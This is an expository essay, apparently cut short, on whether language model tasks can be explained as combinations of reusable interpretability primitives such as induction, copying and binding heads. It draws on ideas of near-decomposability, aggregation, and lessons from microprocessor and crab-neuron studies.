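# Explaining language model tasks as combinations of known primitives

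## What it would mean to explain a task from known parts

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations a neural network uses to produce its outputs. Researchers studying language models have mostly taken one task at a time, such as choosing the right name to finish a sentence, and searched the model for the parts responsible. These searches have repeatedly found some of the same parts, including units that continue a repeated pattern and units that copy a word from earlier in the text. A list of known parts, plus an account of how they combine, might therefore explain how a model does a task that nobody has studied yet. Alternatively, each task may use its own machinery, which researchers would have to work out from scratch.

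### Inside a transformer

Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and sometimes tens of thousands in large ones. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block followed by an MLP block. Each block computes an update and adds it to the vector it receives, rather than overwriting that vector.

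Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. They treat it as a communication channel: every block reads from it, and every block writes to it by adding. After L layers, the vector at a given position is

h_L = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_L + m_L)

where h_0 is the token's starting vector and a_1 and m_1 are the outputs of the attention block and the MLP block in layer 1, and so on up the stack. A final matrix multiplication converts h_L into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a last step rescales the logits into probabilities. Multiplication distributes over addition, so the logit for any candidate word is also a sum, with a separate term for each block. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language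 Models*, write this sum out in full. (A normalisation step complicates it slightly by rescaling the total.)

This additivity is a large part of why people hope to understand a transformer by breaking it into parts. However, the terms are far from independent. Each block computes its update from the stream's contents at that point, so changing an early term also changes later ones.

An attention block consists of several attention heads, which run in parallel and each add their output to the stream. A head moves information from one token position to another. Elhage and colleagues point out that its weights split into two groups. One group determines where the head attends, by comparing the current position with every position up to that point and giving each a share of the attention. The other determines what information the head takes from those positions and in what form it adds that information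 to the current one. For example, a head might always attend to the previous token, whatever it is, and copy that token's identity to the current position. Each head handles only a narrow slice of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can write to different slices without affecting each other.

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) block processes each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of numbers, the block's neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each one, and projects the result back to the original size. Ferrando and colleagues describe a common interpretation in which each neuron detects a pattern and is paired with a vector. The stronger the match, the more of that vector the block adds to the stream. Researchers often trace factual recall to these blocks. The word "component" can mean either an attention head or a whole MLP block.

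Components are coarse, and even single neurons rarely mean one thing. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in an image-recognition network that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Another neuron in the same network detects cars quite cleanly, by checking for windows above and wheels below, but in the next layer the car signal spreads over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. They call this superposition. It is possible because a space with n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. A network could therefore store far more properties than it has neurons, provided that few of them are present at once. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say it is still a hypothesis that large language models do this. They note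 that neurons with several unrelated meanings can arise even in a network that has more neurons than it needs.

Many researchers have therefore changed their unit of analysis to the feature, a direction or learned unit in the model's activations that responds to an interpretable property. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Circuit Tracing*. Whole heads and MLP blocks have interesting roles in particular behaviours, but across all the text a model handles they "play a multitude of unrelated roles". A catalogue of parts is much less useful if the entry for a single head has to list many unrelated jobs.

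A circuit is a small subgraph of the model's units and connections that is causally responsible for a behaviour. Its nodes can be components or features, and its edges are the paths information takes between them. Some researchers look for one circuit for a whole task, which in practice means a dataset of similar prompts, while others trace the circuit for a single prompt.

### Finding the parts that matter

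Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses this prompt to explain how to find the units behind the answer.

The older technique is ablation, which removes a unit's contribution to see what depends on it. Researchers set the unit's output to zero or to its average over many texts. The average is slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside the network. If the model then stops answering "Rome", the unit mattered, but it is hard to tell what it contributed. The prompt is in English, states a fact about a location, and concerns the Colosseum, and disrupting how the model handles any of these can spoil the answer.

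Activation patching varies one of them and holds the others fixed:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite the output of one unit, such as an MLP block, with the value saved from the Louvre run. Let the rest of the computation proceed as usual.
3. Check how far the logits have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat for every other unit of interest.

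The effect of a unit is the score without the patch minus the score with it. A typical score is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". For example, if the score is 5 without the patch and 1 with it, the unit's effect is 4.

The direction of the patch changes what the experiment can establish. Putting Louvre activations into the Colosseum run tests whether a unit is necessary for the answer "Rome". Putting a Colosseum activation into the Louvre run tests whether the unit is sufficient to produce "Rome". A unit can pass one test and fail the other. If either of two heads can produce the answer alone, breaking one leaves the answer intact, and real models contain backup heads that become active when the usual head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so an ablation there would show less than a third of what the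 original head normally contributes. If both heads are needed, restoring only one does not produce "Rome".

Another limitation of patching is that it detects only units that deal with the difference between the two prompts. If we swap activations between a sentence about Angela Merkel as leader of Germany and one about Joe Biden as leader of America, we will find the units that handle the person. We won't find whatever makes the answer a country, because it does the same thing on both prompts. This is a problem for explaining a task from known parts, since a narrow comparison is most likely to miss the most general parts of a mechanism.

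### From single circuits to a catalogue

The idea that circuits might be reusable goes back to *Zoom In*, where Olah and colleagues made the deliberately speculative claim that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". They described their evidence as anecdotal. A few low-level features, such as curve detectors, had appeared in several vision networks. If the claim held in its strongest sense, they wrote, one could imagine a "periodic table of visual features". They also borrowed the term "motif" from systems biology, where it means a wiring pattern that recurs in many networks. One example came from their image model, which detected left-facing and right-facing dog heads along separate paths and then merged the two. They suspected that studying motifs might eventually matter more than studying individual circuits.

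Much of the later discussion of this claim is about whether different networks converge. Barez and colleagues report support for a weak version, in which separately trained models learn similar algorithms, and less support for a strong version, in which their internal representations also match. A catalogue of one model's parts doesn't depend on either version, because a network could use the same fifty parts for everything it does even if no other network had them.

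Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) describe two extremes of reuse within a model in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They found that two dissimilar tasks share most of their important attention heads, and they hope that a fairly small set of task-general building blocks may explain the behaviour of large language models. In their "most pessimistic case", "every different task is handled idiomatically by the model". A researcher with a circuit for every task would then be no better off than one with only the full model.

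Suppose a model performs 1,000 tasks, each with a circuit of 20 parts. If the circuits share no parts, someone has to find and describe 20,000 of them, and each new task adds 20 more. If a catalogue of 50 parts serves all the tasks, there are only 50 parts to describe, plus a recipe for each task showing which parts feed into which. If the recipes follow from a general rule, the total stays close to 50 descriptions, and a new task adds almost no work. But if each task uses 5 parts from the catalogue and 15 of its own, there are 15,050 parts to describe, so the catalogue saves only about a quarter of the work, even though every circuit contains familiar parts.

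The figure of 1,000 is uncertain because the tasks people name may not match the model's own divisions. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests this on four standard tasks, including arithmetic and sequence completion, split into 32 variants. It checks whether the circuit found on one variant also reproduces the model's behaviour on another variant of the same task. This worked in both directions for only 43 of 136 pairs. A single named task may therefore involve several mechanisms, which means more work for anyone going circuit by circuit and more for a catalogue to explain.

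### Four conditions

A primitive is a component or operation with a stable, describable function that a model uses in many tasks. To say that known primitives explain how a model does its tasks is really to say four things at once:

1. The parts recur. The same units take part in the mechanisms of many tasks.
2. They keep their roles. What a unit does in one task is what it does in the others.
3. They combine by a general rule. Someone who knows the parts can work out what they will do together, without studying each combination afresh.
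4. Little is left over. Once the parts and the rule are in place, the mechanism contains little task-specific structure, meaning anything beyond shared primitives and the rule for combining them.

Recurrence is the easiest of these to show, but it proves very little on its own. Every task a transformer performs uses multiplication and addition, but that doesn't explain how it performs any of them. A head can appear in many circuits merely because the model needs it to process any text. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) raises this possibility as an objection to earlier findings of overlap. A head can also appear in two circuits and do unrelated work in each. So a count of shared parts needs to be accompanied by a check of what those parts do in each circuit.

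A rule for combining parts would have to cover more than the addition of their outputs in the residual stream. It would also have to predict how one part responds to what another has written. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the mixture of the two words by raising the logit for "Prize". If the prompt is replaced with random words, restoring either signal alone has no effect, but restoring both brings back the answer. This is an interaction, meaning a joint effect that can't be predicted from the separate effects, and a general rule would have to predict it. The rule would also have to cover routing, the computation that determines which mechanism acts on which input. Fifty parts can form 125,000 chains of three,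 and a list of the parts is not enough to predict which chain the model will run.

Even parts that recur, keep their roles and combine by a known rule can explain very little. For example, an engineer can build any digital logic circuit out of NAND gates, which all perform the same fixed, perfectly understood function. Someone who knows all about NAND gates still knows almost nothing about what a particular chip is for, because that depends on how its gates are connected.

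The Nobel circuit has a remainder of this kind. Its head is general, since it would carry any word to the position after it, but its neuron serves a single phrase. A defender of the catalogue can reply that the real primitive is the look-up of a stored association, and that "Nobel Peace, therefore Prize" is just one entry in the store. That seems fair for a fact. It is much less convincing if the stored items include procedures that each have to be discovered separately, because calling them look-ups leaves the procedures themselves unexplained. Many disagreements about whether a task has been explained will depend on how much of the model's task-specific material counts as data and how much as mechanism.

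## When knowing the parts explains the whole

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes a complex system as a large number of parts that "interact in a nonsimple way". Simon argues that the whole is more than the sum of its parts in a practical sense, because someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction may still struggle to infer what the whole does. He then identifies a class of systems for which this inference is much easier.

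### Near-decomposability

A system is nearly decomposable if its parts fall into groups that interact strongly within themselves and weakly with each other. Ando and Simon (1961) worked out the mathematics in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, and Simon illustrates the idea with a building. The outside walls insulate perfectly, the walls between rooms insulate well, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the differences within each room even out in hours, while those between rooms take days. Each room therefore behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run it depends on the others only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough to track the long-run changes.

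A four-variable version shows where this stops working. Rooms A and B have two cubicles each. Heat flows at rate 1 between cubicles in the same room, and at a smaller rate ε between each cubicle and its neighbour in the other room. With time in hours, the temperatures follow

dA₁/dt = (A₂ − A₁) + ε(B₁ − A₁)
dA₂/dt = (A₁ − A₂) + ε(B₂ − A₂)

and the same equations with A and B exchanged. Suppose room A starts at 30 and 20 degrees and room B at 20 and 10. The gap between the two cubicles in a room shrinks as 10e^(−2t), and the gap between the two room averages shrinks as 10e^(−2εt). If ε is 0.01, the second gap takes a hundred times as long to close.

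If we treat the rooms separately, we set ε to zero and predict that room A's average temperature will stay at 25 degrees forever. Its true average is 20 + 5e^(−2εt).

| ε | Cubicles in a room agree to within 0.5° | Separate treatment is wrong by 1° |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | after 1.5 hours | after 112 hours |
| 0.01 | after 1.5 hours | after 11 hours |
| 0.1 | after 1.5 hours | after 1.1 hours |
| 1 | after 1.5 hours | after 7 minutes |

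When ε is 0.01, treating the rooms separately stays accurate for a long time after each one has settled. When ε is 0.1, this treatment becomes inaccurate before the rooms have settled. When ε is 1, the links between rooms are as strong as the links inside them, so there is no reason to group the cubicles by room.

A model with two variables, the room averages, corrects the long-run error, and it is exact here because the layout is symmetrical. For less symmetrical systems, Courtois (1975) showed in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* that accuracy depends on the maximum coupling between groups and on properties of the groups themselves, including how hard each one is to split further.

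The heat equations are linear, so a small leak causes only a small error at first. *Simon on complexity* (2013) identifies non-linearity as a problem for Simon's view. For example, suppose room A has a heater that switches on when the average falls below 24.5 degrees. With ε at 0.01, the separate treatment predicts that it never will. But the heater comes on after about five hours, when the predicted temperature is off by only half a degree. Transformers contain many non-linear steps, so researchers can't assume that a weak connection between two parts is safe to ignore.

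Transformers also fit Simon's picture awkwardly in other ways. He observes that strongly interacting parts are usually close together in physical and biological systems, but that nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong, specific interactions at a distance. Attention heads do too. In his economic example, he makes an exception for consumption because it has strong links to most other sectors. The residual stream is similar because every block reads from it and writes to it. The architecture alone therefore doesn't settle whether a model is nearly decomposable, so this has to be measured.

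Simon had a reason to expect it in nature. He compared two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. One builds stable units of ten parts and then combines them, while the other has to start the watch again after every interruption. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred as each part is added, Simon estimated that the second watchmaker needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. Evolution should likewise favour systems made from stable subassemblies. It is unclear how far this argument applies to a neural network, because training adjusts all the weights together.

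He also considered whether the systems we understand tend to be nearly decomposable because the others "escape our observation and our understanding". A catalogue of primitives could have the same bias, since the mechanisms that separate cleanly are the easiest to find and name.

### When the whole is only a sum

In the simplest case, organisation doesn't matter at all. Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, gives four conditions that a property of a system must meet to be a mere aggregate of the properties of its parts:

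1. Rearranging the parts, or swapping them for equivalent ones, leaves the property unchanged.
2. Adding or removing parts changes how much of the property there is, but not what kind of property it is.
3. Splitting the system into subsystems and regrouping them leaves the property unchanged.
4. The parts do not cooperate with or inhibit each other in producing it.

Mass meets all four conditions, but volume doesn't, because salt and water take up less space once the salt has dissolved. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, fails the fourth condition because its four subunits take up and release oxygen more efficiently together than they would separately.

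Wimsatt's main illustration is a set of amplifiers. Suppose three of them multiply a signal by 2, 3 and 5. In a chain they multiply it by 30, whatever their order or grouping, so the total gain looks like an aggregate property. If an engineer instead feeds the signal to the first two in parallel, adds their outputs and passes the sum to the third, the total gain is (2 + 3) × 5 = 25. If the amplifiers with gains of 3 and 5 are the parallel pair, it is (3 + 5) × 2 = 16. A list of the parts therefore doesn't determine the total gain.

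Even in a chain, the order matters once the amplifiers have realistic output limits. Suppose the one with a gain of 2 can't produce more than 10 volts. A 1-volt signal leaves the chain at 30 volts if that amplifier comes first, but at only 10 if it comes last, because the signal reaches it at 15 volts and doubling that would exceed its limit.

Wimsatt argues that most apparent cases of aggregation depend on something people have held constant without noticing, such as the wiring of amplifiers in a chain. A transformer's logit also looks like an aggregate because it is a sum of block outputs, but removing one block can change the outputs of others.

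He also borrows a distinction from the biologist Richard Levins between aggregate, composed and evolved systems. In a composed system, like an engineer's circuit, the wiring matters, but each part can be completely specified by studying it in isolation. In an evolved system, the subsystems have developed together, and it may be hard even to decide what they are. People who hope to explain language models with a catalogue of primitives are assuming that a trained model is close to a composed system. This is a substantial assumption, because training resembles evolution at least as much as it resembles engineering.

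### Finding parts and measuring their interactions

In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson describe two strategies scientists use to look for mechanisms. Decomposition divides what the system does into simpler operations, and localisation assigns each operation to a part. Both are heuristics, useful for starting an investigation but capable of failing. The system may not perform the operations the scientist had in mind, or it may perform one of them through many parts. For example, someone who looks for the head that carries digits when a model adds numbers assumes both that the model carries digits and that one head does it. If no such head turns up, either assumption could be wrong.

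Wimsatt says that claims to have explained a whole by its parts tend to be stronger early in a research programme than later. Interpretability is a young field, which is a reason to treat its tidiest explanations with some caution.

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), another philosopher, Carl Craver, proposed a test for whether a part belongs to a mechanism. Changing the part should change what the whole does, and changing what the whole does should change the part. Ablation tests only the first condition. Cutting the power stops a calculator from adding, but the power supply does much the same thing whether the calculator is adding or idle, so it isn't part of the mechanism for addition. Similarly, a head that a model needs for processing any text isn't necessarily part of the mechanism for a particular task, even if ablating it stops the model from doing that task.

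The second half of the test is harder to apply to a language model. Researchers usually have to change the prompt to make the model start or stop doing a task, and a new prompt also changes the activity of units that merely respond to the wording. A unit that the model needs for all text and that also responds to wording could pass both halves without doing anything specific to the task.

Ablating parts together shows whether their contributions are separate. Let E(a) be the fall in a model's score after removing part a, and E(a,b) the fall after removing both a and b. The interaction is

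I(a,b) = E(a,b) − E(a) − E(b)

Suppose the score is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one, and that it starts at 5. Removing either head a or head b alone lowers it to 4.5, but removing both lowers it to 0. The separate effects are 0.5 each and the joint effect is 5, so the interaction is 5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 4. Backup heads produce this pattern of small separate effects and a large joint effect.

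If the model needs both heads, removing either one reduces the score to 0, and removing the second has no further effect. The interaction is then 5 − 5 − 5 = −5. An interaction of zero means the two effects add.

This measure depends on the scale of the score. Suppose that removing either head lowers the logit difference from 5 to 3, and removing both lowers it to 1. The interaction in logits is zero. On the same numbers, the probability of choosing the right answer over the wrong one falls from 99.3% to 95.3% without one head, and to 73.1% without both, so the interaction is about 18 percentage points. Wimsatt makes a similar choice of scale when he counts amplifiers in a chain as non-interacting. Their gains multiply, but they add on a logarithmic scale such as decibels.

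Checking pairs can also miss interactions among larger groups. If any one of three heads can do a job alone, removing one or two of them has no effect, and every pairwise interaction is zero. Only removing all three reveals that they matter. With 50 parts there are 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, so testing every group quickly takes a lot of compute.

### A chip with no secrets

These methods are usually hard to judge because nobody knows the right answer in advance. Jonas and Kording (2017) avoided this problem in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by applying standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They simulated all 3,510 transistors while the chip started up three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall). They had a complete wiring diagram and could record or disable any part of the chip.

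Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time. In 1,565 cases there was no effect, and in 1,560 cases none of the games would start. The other 385 transistors were necessary for only one or two of the three games. Jonas and Kording say it would be "grossly misleading" to call a transistor that is necessary only for Donkey Kong a Donkey Kong transistor, because the transistors implement simple functions, such as parts of an adder. They also doubt that the pattern of damage would generalise to other games.

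Other methods had similar problems. The activity of a few transistors closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel, although the ones examined had no direct role in setting it. Most pairs of transistors were only weakly correlated, which suggests that they act independently, but a model built on that assumption failed badly at predicting the activity of many transistors together. A statistical summary of the whole chip picked out real signals, including its clock, but didn't reveal how the chip processes information.

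Engineers can explain this chip very well in terms of its parts. One part fetches instructions from memory, another decodes them, registers hold numbers, and an arithmetic unit operates on those numbers. Each part contains many transistors, but the explanation mostly leaves out individual transistors. The experiment is therefore compatible with explaining a whole from its parts. The problems come from choosing units at the wrong level and from inferring a unit's function from the behaviour that fails without it. If removing an attention head damages only one of the tested tasks, that is weak evidence that the head's function is specific to that task.

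Jonas and Kording caution that brains differ from processors in many ways. Starting a game exercises many functions at once, so they think disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation. Interpretability researchers can get closer to this ideal by writing pairs of prompts that differ in only one respect.

### A circuit with a known wiring diagram

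The stomatogastric ganglion is a small group of neurons that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. It produces two main rhythms. *Coupling between fast and slow oscillator circuits in Cancer borealis is temperature-compensated* (2021) reports that the pyloric rhythm repeats about once a second and the gastric mill rhythm every 6 to 10 seconds. Biologists have studied the circuit for decades and know how its neurons connect.

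Even the wiring was hard to establish. In *Understanding Brains*, Marder (2015) recalls that in the early 1980s she and Judith Eisen had recordings from three neurons that were consistent with nine different circuits. They found the right one by inactivating neurons one at a time and in pairs. One neuron, LP, had seemed to inhibit another, AB, directly, but the effect reached AB through its electrical connection with a third type of neuron, PD.

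Knowing the wiring isn't enough to predict what the circuit will do. Marder describes a five-neuron model, loosely based on the crab's circuit, that behaves in many different ways as the strengths of its connections change. Three entirely different mechanisms in this model cause almost identical changes in its activity, so we can't infer the mechanism from the change. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) likewise describes 100 models of the pyloric circuit with different parameters and similar outputs.

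*Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* (2022) explains that many different circuits must produce the same pattern because a circuit's parameters can vary in far more ways than its output can. Circuits that behave alike in normal conditions may respond differently when disturbed, for example by an injected current, and this can expose their differences.

A single neuron's role can also change. In crabs, the LPG neuron is typically active only in the pyloric rhythm. *Neuropeptide Modulation Enables Biphasic Internetwork Coordination via a Dual-Network Neuron* (2024) reports that when researchers applied a neuropeptide, a type of signalling molecule, and silenced the LP neuron, LPG began to alternate between short bursts in time with the pyloric rhythm and longer bursts in time with the gastric mill rhythm. A catalogue that listed LPG as a pyloric neuron would be correct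 for its typical activity but incomplete for its activity under these conditions.

Researchers who have a language model's weights know the strength of every connection exactly, whereas biologists often have to estimate it. But the positions an attention head attends to depend on the text as well as the weights, so the paths that information takes through the model can change from one prompt to the next.

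### Organisation, routing and context

A correct list of parts can leave out how the parts are connected (their organisation), which of them will act, and what changes their behaviour. The amplifiers show why organisation matters, since the same three devices multiply a signal by 30, 25 or 16 depending on the wiring.

In the microprocessor, the instruction decoder does the routing. When the program calls for an addition, the decoder enables the arithmetic unit to add the contents of the registers. Someone could understand the arithmetic unit perfectly and still be unable to predict when the chip will use it.

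Context is whatever changes a part's behaviour while the parts and their connections stay the same, as the neuropeptide does for LPG. Routing and context can be hard to tell apart in a language model because both come from the prompt. For instance, an instruction to answer in French might be routing, if it selects one of two existing mechanisms, or context, if it changes what a single mechanism produces.

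Mechanistic explanations have always included organisation as well as parts, so these omissions leave an explanation unfinished rather than showing that mechanistic explanation fails. Wimsatt's example is an electronic oscillator, which consists of an inductor, a capacitor and a resistor connected to a voltage source. None of the components oscillates alone, but they form an oscillator when wired together correctly. Wimsatt therefore counts oscillation as an emergent property, but the explanation is still reductive because it derives the behaviour from the components and their connections.

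This reply is a convincing defence of mechanistic explanation in general, but it gives less support to the idea that known primitives could explain a new task. An engineer can calculate the oscillator's frequency before building anything. Ignoring resistance, it is 1/(2π√(LC)), where L is the inductance and C the capacitance, so 1 millihenry and 1 microfarad give about 5,000 cycles per second. Circuit theory also covers arrangements of the same components that nobody has tried. Without a theory like this, engineers could still take each new device apart and explain it by its components, but each one would need a new investigation.

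## Four candidate primitives: induction, copying, binding and suppression

Researchers have named many kinds of attention head, but a unit should meet three conditions to count as a primitive. First, we should be able to describe what it does without naming a task. "Copies the token it attends to" meets this condition, but "finds the indirect object" doesn't. Second, altering the unit should change the output in the way its description predicts. Third, the unit should play the same role in contexts other than those where researchers discovered it.

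Induction, copying, binding and suppression are among the best-studied candidates.

### Induction

An induction head continues a repeated pattern. If B followed A earlier in the text and the current token is A again, the head raises the logit of B. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain how two heads in different layers do this on a string such as "A B … A":

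1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from B to the token before it, and writes into B's vector that the previous token was A.
2. At the second A, the induction head compares the current token with the "previous token" information at every earlier position.
3. B's position matches, so the head attends there.
4. The head copies B's identity to the current position, which raises B's logit.

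In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", for example, A is "cat" and B is "sat". The rule works for any A and B, including random tokens that don't normally occur together.

*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) scored heads in eight small models by how much they attend to the token that a repeated pattern predicts. The top scores ranged from 0.87 to 0.98, compared with about 0.01 for a random head. In one of the models, Pythia-70M, removing the top head changed a measure of copying from context by 1.41, while removing the MLP block in the same layer changed it by 2.16. The head therefore has a causal effect on this kind of copying but is not the whole mechanism. The MLP result is harder to interpret, because the model may need that block to process any text.

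Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens, because the weights of large models are hard to analyse directly, so two heads can fit this definition and still work differently. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared two induction heads in the same layer of GPT-2 Small. Head 5.5 (layer 5, head 5) responds when a single token matches, while head 5.1 mostly responds when at least two tokens in a row match, as in "A B C … A B". When they altered real examples so that only one token still matched, head 5.1's average attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43. This looks more like two settings of one mechanism than two mechanisms, but someone who knew only that both were induction heads would make the wrong prediction about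 one of them.

### Copying tokens and copying meanings

Copying is the last step of induction, and other heads do it too. Suppose a head gives a share α of its attention to a position whose vector is x. Let W be the matrix that converts what the head reads into what it writes, and let u be the direction in the residual stream that the model's final matrix uses to score a token t. Ignoring normalisation, the head directly changes t's logit by

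α × u · (Wx)

In a copying head, u · (Wx) is large and positive whenever x represents t, whichever token t is. For instance, if u · (Wx) is 5 and the head gives the position 80% of its attention, the token's logit rises by 4. Copying depends only on what a head writes, so two heads can copy in the same way but follow different rules for where to attend.

A head might also raise a token's logit for some reason other than having read it. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, tested for this in Pythia, a family of models with checkpoints saved throughout training. Their prompts look like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", but early in training these models prefer "John". Dahiya and Blondin identified a set of heads that contribute to the mistake. They replaced what these heads read at the first "John" with what they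 would have read if a different name had been there, and changed nothing else. In all four models they tested, the heads' contribution shifted from "John" towards the substituted name, as it should if the heads copy what they read.

Because the copying was harmful in this case, "supplies the right name" would have been a false description of these heads, although "copies the name it attends to" was true. This is a good reason to describe a unit without mentioning a task.

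It is less clear what counts as copying. Translating a word also carries its meaning over from earlier in the text, but the output tokens are different. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found separate sets of heads for copying tokens and copying meanings. They used words that the model splits into several tokens, such as "waxwing" (w, ax, wing). Just before a repeated "waxwing", a token-level head attends to the next token to copy, while a concept-level head attends to the end of the word, where the model tends to store the word's meaning. To find the concept-level heads, they patched each head's output at that point and measured the probability of "ax", which is two tokens ahead. If patching a head's output raises this probability, the head is probably carrying the whole word.

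They then ablated each set:

| Task | Without token-level heads | Without concept-level heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense | fails | unaffected |
| Copying English words | unaffected | unaffected |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | mostly unaffected | much worse |

In Llama-2-7B, each ablation damages a different task, so general damage to the model cannot explain either result. With 32 token-level heads removed, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it had been repeating exactly, and Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop in an equivalent but shorter form.

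The separation isn't perfect. The results for Pythia-6.9B were less clear, and one of the best token-level heads in Llama-2-7B also attends to the ends of words. Feucht and colleagues suggest that some heads may simply copy the next "thing", whether it is a token or a concept. Still, we can't tell which route a model used just from knowing that it copied an English word.

### Binding

If a text says Alice lives in France and Bob lives in Thailand, the model has to keep track of who lives in which country. It can't rely on facts stored in its weights, because the pairing exists only in this text. Associating each entity with its own attribute is called binding.

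Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models attach matching labels to the members of each pair. The labels are vectors, and the model adds them to the vectors for the words:

Alice: f(Alice) + b₀  France: g(France) + c₀
Bob: f(Bob) + b₁  Thailand: g(Thailand) + c₁

Here f and g represent the words themselves. The labels b₀ and c₀ are paired, as are b₁ and c₁. When asked about Bob, the model retrieves the country whose label is paired with Bob's.

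If this is right, adding c₁ − c₀ to France's vector and subtracting it from Thailand's should swap the countries' labels, so the model should place Alice in Thailand. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference by averaging over 500 samples and tested this on LLaMA-30B. Accuracy on the original pairing fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. It also fell sharply when they swapped the people's labels instead. When they swapped both, the two changes cancelled out and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

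Feng and Steinhardt also moved labels between tasks. In a version with three people, where guessing would give 33% accuracy, labels from the same task gave 88%, labels from a task about fruits gave 80%, and labels from one about coloured shapes gave 71%. This is strong evidence that the model uses the labels in more than one context. They describe binding as one of the "primitive skills" that researchers could decompose reasoning into. However, labels from a task with longer attributes gave only 47%, and they found one question-answering task in which the model binds in an entirely different way.

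To produce an answer, the model has to use these labels. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism for this called a lookback. The model copies a reference, such as "second in the list", to two places. One copy, the address, sits beside information the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the position where the model will need that information. An attention head then matches the pointer to the address and retrieves the information stored there.

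Prakash and colleagues tested Llama-3-70B on questions about two stories with different drinks. In the original story, the right answer was "coffee", the second drink mentioned. In the other story, it was "tea", the first drink mentioned. They copied the vector at the final token from the other story into the original. When they did this in layers 34 to 52, the model output "beer", the first drink in the original story. Since "beer" was not the right answer to either question, the vector must have carried a reference to the first drink rather than the drink itself. After layer 56, the same patch produced "tea", because the model had already retrieved the word.

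A lookback resembles induction, but Prakash and colleagues regard them as different mechanisms. An induction circuit passes information about the earlier A only to the token after it, whereas a lookback makes two copies of the reference, and the head matches one to the other.

#### Three ways to find the same answer

References to list position work well in short texts. To see what happens in longer ones, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, built pairs of prompts on which three possible mechanisms give different answers:

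| Position | Original prompt | Other prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

They patched the vector at the end of the other prompt into the original, just before the model retrieves its answer. If that vector means "the second pair" (the positional mechanism), the model should now answer "jam". If it means "whatever goes with Ann" (the lexical mechanism), the model should answer "ale". If it is a pointer to the word "pie" (the reflexive mechanism), the model should answer "pie".

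All three mechanisms occur. With 20 pairs or triples in the list, the positional mechanism dominates at the beginning and end, but in the middle it becomes imprecise, often leads to a neighbouring entry, and accounts for only about 20% of the model's answers. The other two mechanisms make up for this, and the order of words within each clause affects which of them contributes more. Attention only runs backwards, so in "Tim loves tea" the position of "Tim" can't contain information about tea. The model therefore can't answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a "Tim" that carries the label "tea", and it relies more on the reflexive pointer.

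Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in a formula for the logit of the candidate in group i:

Yᵢ = w_pos × N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex × [i = l] + w_ref × [i = r]

The numbers p, l and r identify the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. N is a bell curve centred on p, and its width σ depends on p. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The lexical and reflexive weights also vary with position. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the formula's predictions for Gemma-2-2B scored 0.95. A version that used only an exact list position scored 0.44, worse than giving every candidate the same probability.

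The fit is very good, but the mechanisms interact. The lexical signal is stronger when it points close to the positional signal and weaker when it points close to the reflexive signal. A sum of separate terms can't fully capture this.

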